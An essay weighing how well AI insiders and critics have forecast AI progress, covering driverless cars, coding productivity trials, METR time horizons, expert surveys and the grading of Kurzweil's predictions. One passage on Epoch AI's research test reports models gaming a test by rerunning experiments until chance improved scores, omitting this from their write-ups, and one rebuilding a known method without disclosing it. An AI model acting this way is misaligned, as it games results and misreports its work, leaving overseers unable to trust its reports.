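Even a correct forecast about images would not have justified the advice, because radiologists also decide which scans to take, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors. In a study at three Vancouver hospitals, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.64). A hospital whose patients need more scans every year could use the extra capacity without dismissing anyone.

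### Driverless cars

| Forecast | Deadline | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Late. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch | End of 2017 | Late at best. A Tesla owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast drive of this sort in December 2025 |
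| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Wrong. Tesla opened its first small service in June 2025 |

Brin expected driverless cars within five years, and they took eight. Musk expected his cross-country drive within 14 months, and it took more than nine years even on a generous reading. By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week, so anyone who thought driverless taxis would never work was wrong too. But LeCun could still say in October 2026 that no company had built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

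For Zimmer's forecast to come true, companies had to build fleets, satisfy regulators and undercut drivers who bring their own cars, as well as make a car that could drive itself. The driving itself was late too. A taxi service has to cope with roadworks, fog and confused pedestrians millions of times with hardly any failures, while a demonstration needs only one good trip. Some insiders understood this. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, said in 2018 that self-driving cars would always have some constraints on where and when they could drive.

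### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within a year it might be writing essentially all of it. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked the 90 percent claim false as of September 2025.

Readers of that list disagreed about what Amodei had meant. Lines of code are easy to count, but a short script can produce millions of useless ones. He probably meant economically useful code, since he was talking about jobs, but then someone has to decide which code is useful. One reader linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

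Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code has since come true, or nearly so, at the leading labs, though several months later than he said. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems. That is an insider's impression, not a count, but it fits other evidence from Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the prediction has come true for programming in general. METR (February 2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, cited a statistic that Claude Code writes about 4% of the commits (saved changes) on GitHub, where many of the world's programmers keep their code. AI's total share is higher because other tools write code too, but 4% is far below 90%.

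Even a precise figure for AI's share of the code would not measure how much faster AI makes programmers. If a programmer spends an hour correcting what a model wrote in a minute, the model still wrote most of the lines.

### The developers who thought they were faster

METR measured the speed directly in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how it worked:

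1. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.
2. For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take them with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available.
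4. They recorded how long each task took, including the changes that reviewers asked for.

The researchers wanted to know the change in time due to AI:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers estimated the effect from 246 tasks, adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. They also described the study in detail to outside experts, asked them to forecast the result and paid them for accuracy. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier labs.

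| Estimate | Change in time due to AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the work | −24% |
| The developers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and afterwards the developers believed it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, but the whole interval is far from anyone's forecast.

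The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but not whether AI was helping. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They may have misjudged AI's effect partly because using it felt easier. Screen recordings show that when using AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing what it wrote.

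Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked knowledge that they had never written down. Most of these conditions are unusual, and a beginner starting a small project might well have gained from the same tools. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest.

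Machine-learning experts knew far more than economists about the tools, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The developers came closest, but they still predicted a speedup when AI slowed them down, and several months of experience barely changed their minds. So a developer's report that AI has made them 20% faster is weak evidence that it has, since these developers still believed in a speedup that hadn't happened.

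### What changed in the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed over 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that AI had cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The cut was 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

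Both intervals include zero, and METR called its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up. The data were weak mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

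These problems mostly hide gains from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis, supports this. It estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, the ones they were most likely to hold back.

The returning developers' result changed from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes it as essentially unchanged, apparently because the two numbers are so close. Like most of Marcus's examples, the 2025 slowdown was a sound result about particular tools that quickly went out of date. Anyone who cites it alone in late 2026 is describing software that few programmers still use.

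METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Because the pilot only compared the two models on one task, it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working alone.

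### More code and more software

Two 2026 studies measured what programmers produced rather than how long they took. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise. That is a success for the tools, although developers told to double their output can also split the same work into more pull requests.

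Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved existing programs without producing a new release. But much of it seems to have been held up before release, and data from 22,000 developers suggests that review and bugs were slowing it down. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 these developers' individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster.

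At Anthropic the increase was larger still. In the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research this was worth, using a standard formula from economics:

growth in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies their output by √8, or about 2.8. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same job, and people also use it for programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa adjusts for this and estimates about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. Progress in AI also depends on computing power. In one rough model that Kwa cites, 2.8 times the output per researcher makes overall research only about 1.8 times as fast, so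 "eight times as much code" and "1.8 times as fast" could describe the same lab.

METR later got access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take the estimate largely on trust, though METR had no part in building the models.

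### The bet on steady progress

The insiders' most successful forecast was that models would keep improving if companies gave them more computing power, data and training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%, provided the model and its data grew in step. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A critic who expected the curve to flatten at GPT-2's size would have been proven wrong by 2023. Insiders who expected lower loss to bring broader ability made far better predictions than critics who treated each failure as a sign that the approach had reached its limit.

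METR's time horizons track ability itself. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks and on 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, not the time the model works, and it doesn't measure performance on tasks unlike those in the set.

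In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the best model's horizon would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

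Some bold forecasts were right. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But people who expected the same milestone a year earlier were wrong about the date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonable arguments that an eight-hour horizon might arrive by August 2025. It didn't, even though progress that year was faster than the historical trend.

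Ajeya Cotra found the pace of progress hard to judge even though she works at METR. In January 2026, her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that by March the new Claude result had persuaded her this was much too low, and she raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks, and she had doubted that anyone could measure a horizon as long as 100 hours. Still, she may have overreacted to one noisy estimate, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

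Statisticians trust the doubling time more than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error could easily occur with long tasks, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are about as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Growth through that range therefore looked more impressive than it was. Growth since March 2025 has been above that range, where longer tasks do get steadily harder for AI.

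A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own best figure is about as long, but at only 50% reliability, so its 80% figure must be considerably shorter. Some tasks that staff gave the models may also have been impossible for anyone. The gap would still be large even if these objections cut it by a factor of ten.

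### Inventing a training method

Several AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of how close they were. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that introduced a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, the same starting point and 3,000 hours each on specialized chips. Each model had to devise its own training method, run the experiments and write up the results.

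Fable 5 didn't improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models repeated almost the same experiment until chance produced a better score, and by Fable 5's own description its repeats had no other purpose. Its final report hardly mentioned them, and Sol's omitted them altogether.

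Two newer models had probably been trained on the paper, so Owen and Bye could no longer test whether they would invent the method. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that the models still have difficulty implementing an idea even when they don't have to come up with it.

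The comparison is harsh in that Epoch chose a human paper because its method worked. Most researchers given one attempt and the same budget would probably not match it either. The misleading write-ups are more worrying for alignment researchers, because a lab that gives research to such models has to check everything they report.

The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to automate engineering before the generation of ideas, starting with coding. The results so far fit that order. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at leading labs but still does badly on much of the other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical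 arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Are insiders better on ability than on work?

Insiders may be good at predicting what AI systems will be able to do but bad at predicting when this will change people's work. Hinton's prediction fits this hypothesis reasonably well, since AI did learn to read some scans and hospitals hired more radiologists anyway. The machine-learning experts in METR's trial fit it too. They knew that models were getting better at code and wrongly inferred that programmers would be faster. Both predictions drew a conclusion about a whole job from one task, without accounting for the rest of the job.

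Driverless cars don't fit this pattern, because the cars themselves were late. Neither does a forecast by the AI developer Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The forecast was marked false by jessicata. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded had overestimated progress, though people who expect something dramatic are more likely to publish a prediction. One that came true was by an outsider, Marcus, who said that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of that year.

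Insiders have also been right, or too cautious, about work. Krafcik was right about the limits of driverless cars, and the researchers Owen interviewed were right about coding. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its overall progress by well under two times, a modest claim for a company with a product to sell. By the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's speedup was about two times. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly double what AI Digest's respondents had forecast.

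The hypothesis also doesn't explain the error of METR's developers, who misjudged what a tool was doing for them that week, rather than a future ability or the pace of adoption. Insiders do best when they extend a curve that has been measured many times, such as loss or time horizons, and much worse when they convert that curve into hours saved or jobs replaced, which hardly anyone had measured until recently. AI itself has also improved fastest on easily checked tasks. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers and labs can train models on the grades.

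So it matters what an insider has measured. Years of data support a lab's staff when they say the next model will complete longer coding tasks, but if they say it will halve the time a project takes, a listener can ask whether anyone has timed the project with and without AI.

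## What each group believes, knows and stands to gain

Knowing whether a speaker is an insider or an outsider helps only if the two groups differ in what they believe, what they know or what they gain by being believed. Surveys suggest that their beliefs differ less than the public debate implies.

### How far the groups differ

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, puts the same precisely worded questions to people from different professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, and LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy.

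Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts of AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%) and describe this rate as similar to what chance would produce. Chance should produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold, so 32 would be surprising if the comparisons were independent. But the same people answered many of the questions, so a few extra optimists in one group could account for several of the differences.

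This result counts against the stereotype of skeptical economists and excited engineers, but the panel could have missed a moderate gap between the two groups. On driverless taxis in 2030, a random expert's forecast was higher than a random member of the public's 26 percentage points more often than it was lower. The standard test would miss a gap of that size between the panel's 76 industry staff and 68 economists about one time in four.

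Few of the industry group are insiders in the strict sense, either. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the leading labs made up 18% of the experts invited and 8% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to the lab staff who responded, the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for the missing responses if the lab staff who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

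Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. You could not have predicted from an expert's profession which quarter they were in.

Company leaders expect far more than the panel does. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and in August 2025 estimated that AGI was five to ten years away. Amodei has warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, while the median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030.

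The panel's best-known estimate is harder to compare with these statements. The Institute described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer, and asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that it matched reality best. The average answer was 23%. That is a predicted share of panelists, which is different from the probability that most of them will choose "rapid". Someone certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would choose it would answer 23%, but would give no chance of a majority doing so.

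The widest gap in these data is between a few executives and nearly everyone else, including others in their own industry. Some of this gap may reflect the difference Steinhardt noticed between offhand remarks and written forecasts that can earn a reward.

### How the panel's views have moved

In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half, while the public's average hardly changed.

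The superforecasters now predicted some milestones earlier than the experts did. They expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than the experts, so anyone who still cites them to temper expert enthusiasm is using old information.

Experts in the same survey also estimated when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Under the survey's strict definition, the system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the work of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a midpoint of 2050 if it does. Those answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI usually don't mention that it assumes AGI will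 happen.

The panel's median has been too low on some questions about what AI can do. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it sounds, but it still took only weeks to reach the score forecast for 2030.

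The forecast for the Millennium Prize problems was a more striking miss. In 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by the end of 2027. The figures were 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came out in September and November 2026. If either counts, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 and the 60% forecast has a score of 0.16, although both came from the same misjudgment of how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

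Some panelists gave low numbers for a reason unrelated to AI. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication, which they thought ruled out the early dates. Others doubted AI's ability. One mathematician wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work "at all". That may have been a fair description of the models then available, but it was a poor guide to what models could do the following year.

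Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and that people would see the result within a year and a half. Panelists with low forecasts tended to ignore this or dismiss it as corporate talk, and one cited the prize institute's president, who had said that AI was "very far away". Hassabis was wrong about his own company, since OpenAI solved one first, about two months after his deadline. But a panelist who took his remark seriously would have made a much better forecast than one who discounted it because of who he was.

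Forecasters were still too cautious after the Navier–Stokes proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. In June, the median forecast from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a millennium problem* (2024) was that an AI would solve one by itself in December 2035. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may stay open for some time.

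### Researchers outside the panel

Most AI researchers don't build frontier systems, and many of them doubt that the insiders' main method will be enough to produce AGI. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Some 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun's position was close to the majority view in this sample. But the answers are hard to check against later events, because the question gave no date and didn't define "current approaches". Someone who regards training models to reason step by step as a new method could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon.

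A much larger survey shows how much answers depend on wording. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at top AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap must come from how people think about the words "task" and "occupation". The gap is far larger than any difference between professions in the LEAP data.

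Survey results can also depend on who replies. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to an earlier survey of AI authors had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that newer and less-cited researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 natural language processing researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. They asked respondents for their own views and for a guess at how many others in the field would agree. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents guessed 47%. They underestimated how many of their peers thought linguistic structure and help from other disciplines mattered.

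So researchers on both sides overestimated how common faith in scaling was. A critic who attacked "the field" for that faith was attacking a small minority, and a doubter inside the field may have kept quiet for fear of being alone. The survey doesn't show whether the minority was right.

These surveys include few linguists and hardly any philosophers, and LEAP has no category for either. The largest survey of philosophers, the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, had 1,785 respondents, but its AI questions were about consciousness. About 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 39% said so of future ones. What the systems can do can't be inferred from these answers, so nobody can say what a typical philosopher or linguist expects of AI. Bender, Chomsky and Dreyfus became known because they chose to speak, and colleagues with milder views had less reason to.

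### What insiders see first

Insiders have one clear advantage in that they can use models before anyone else. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model is a well-documented example. It had been in training since late August 2026 and was significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI set it to work on all six open Millennium problems, eventually running as many as 10,000 agents at once. The agents had a solution to one of the problems after about 88 hours. The company announced the solution on 8 September, when the model was still unavailable to the public (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026).

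OpenAI's staff were surprised as well. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. Their access to the model let them see the result earlier, but their forecast was still wrong.

Private news also travels between labs before it reaches the public. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made their own breakthrough on a related problem on 15 August. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems prompted the company's attempt. Someone with friends at either company could have known a week early that something important had happened, though the rumor was wrong about the details.

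The table gives rough delays for five cases. In the first two, outsiders were waiting to use a model, and in the others they were waiting to read a result.

| Case | Insiders had it | Outsiders could check it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (training finished) | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | By 20 December 2024 (announced) | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough | 15 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 24 days |
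| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 3 days |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 4 days |

Companies release results quickly because they want the credit, and outsiders can check a result almost at once if it comes with a formal proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included such a proof, in Lean. But a proof doesn't show outsiders how often the model fails or what data went into the model. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, which outsiders can't determine from the proof. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

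A delay of four to seven months is long given the pace of AI progress in 2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they grow by a factor of about 2.2 in four months and nearly four in seven. An insider who has used the next model may have seen it finish tasks twice as long as any that an outsider has seen a model finish.

The value of the lead depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A simple way to gauge it is:

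share of the forecast period already seen = insider's lead / length of the forecast

A four-month lead over outsiders covers two-thirds of a six-month forecast, a third of a one-year forecast and about 3% of a ten-year forecast. This measure is crude, because insiders also know about unpublished failures at their company and about planned training runs and chip orders, which may tell them something about the next year or two. They usually know much less about their rivals' models. Still, the measure suggests that the lead justifies giving insiders a lot of extra weight on what the next release will do, but almost none on what AI will do in 2036.

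The extra weight given to insiders' claims should also expire. If a lab's staff say in June that an internal model has changed their minds, they may well be right, but outsiders should be able to see why by the following spring. If the company has released the model by then and nobody outside can find the difference, the June claim no longer deserves extra weight.

### Companies' reasons to exaggerate

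Selective reporting is the easiest distortion to measure, because outsiders can repeat the test later. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the model released the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems, and the released model was not identical to the one it had announced, so the gap isn't evidence of dishonesty. But anyone who planned around the December figure overestimated the released model's score by a factor of about 2.5.

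Companies can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular site that ranks chatbots by user votes. If all 27 were equally good and only luck separated their scores, the best would still be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level. A reader who sees only that score can't correct for this without knowing how many versions were tested.

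It is much harder to measure whether money changes what insiders believe. Goldman's cancer-drug comparison has no close equivalent in AI. LEAP comes nearest, and although it included few staff from the leading labs, it found no clear tendency for industry staff to expect more from AI than economists do. Financial interest may affect what a company's leaders say in public more than what its employees expect, which would explain this finding, but that is a guess.

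Financial interest can't explain every insider's optimism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast very fast progress, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although the company later dropped its threat to take them. His forecasts may be wrong, but he didn't hold them to protect the shares.

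Companies can also have a reason to understate dangerous abilities, as some of the Cybench forecasters assumed. When they do, a reader who always assumes that abilities are lower than the company claims will make the error worse. It is safer to ask which answer would have benefited the company on that particular question.

### Who joins a lab in the first place

People who expect fast progress have more reason to join a frontier lab, so lab staff could be more optimistic than other researchers even if working there taught them nothing. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers expect AGI within ten years, and the labs hire 20 of those 30 and 10 of the other 70. Two-thirds of lab staff now expect AGI within ten years, compared with one in seven of the researchers outside. A journalist who interviewed both groups might conclude that lab staff know something alarming, even though the difference came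 entirely from who the labs hired.

This sorting is plausible, but none of these surveys measures how strong it is. That would require recording people's forecasts before they joined and again a year or two later. Until then, the number of insiders who share a belief is weaker evidence than it looks, and changes of mind are more informative. If a skeptic joins a lab and becomes convinced, or an enthusiast leaves unimpressed, something they saw there probably changed their mind.

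A similar selection effect applies to critics. A linguist who is impressed by language models may start working with them and stop being counted as an outside critic. The critics who remain will be the least impressed, whatever the evidence. If an outlet always asks the same five skeptics for comment, it will report that critics are unmoved even when most people who once agreed with them have changed their minds.

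### What critics stand to gain

Critics also have something to gain. Marcus writes a widely read newsletter, whose subscribers presumably want skepticism, and published *Taming Silicon Valley* in 2024. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. Linguists who have argued for decades that children need innate rules could also lose standing in their field if a program with no built-in grammar learns grammar from text.

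Critics have a motive, as executives do, but nobody has measured how much it changes what they say, so all of this remains suspicion. Several critics have published evidence against positions associated with them. Lake and Baroni built the network that solved most of their own test, and Marcus praised the Riemann proof within days. Academics can win more admiration for overturning their own result than for repeating it, so their rewards do not all favor staying skeptical.

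Fame has a better-documented effect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and found that those the media consulted most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. He thinks this is because journalists prefer people who apply one big idea with great confidence, and such people forecast badly. His experts were not forecasting AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but chief executives and professional skeptics have the same incentive to sound confident.

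Headlines can also oversimplify who did the work. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) doesn't mention Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, in its title. A commentator who says that AI did it alone, or that Alpöge did it all, is easier to quote than one who explains how they divided the work.

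## How failed predictions are graded and excused

People who gain from making a prediction also gain when it is graded generously. As Goldman argued, track records may be the best evidence a non-specialist can get about an expert. But someone has to compile them, and two graders can give the same list of predictions scores that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### One record, five scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early systems for recognizing text and speech, made many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong and colleagues split the ones for 2009 into 172 statements for volunteers to judge. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people from LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit signed up, and nine followed through. Each judged the statements in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers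 accepted anything that had come true by 2011, but they had to consider whether a statement would have helped someone making plans in 1999. Of their 531 verdicts, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", or 42% in all.

Kurzweil's own figures are much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an early count in which he called 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he expanded the count to 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe both counts as reviews he commissioned, but he wrote the second himself, in the first person. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy on the same predictions at 7%.

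| Grader | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | Entirely or essentially correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 172 statements | True or weakly true | 42% |
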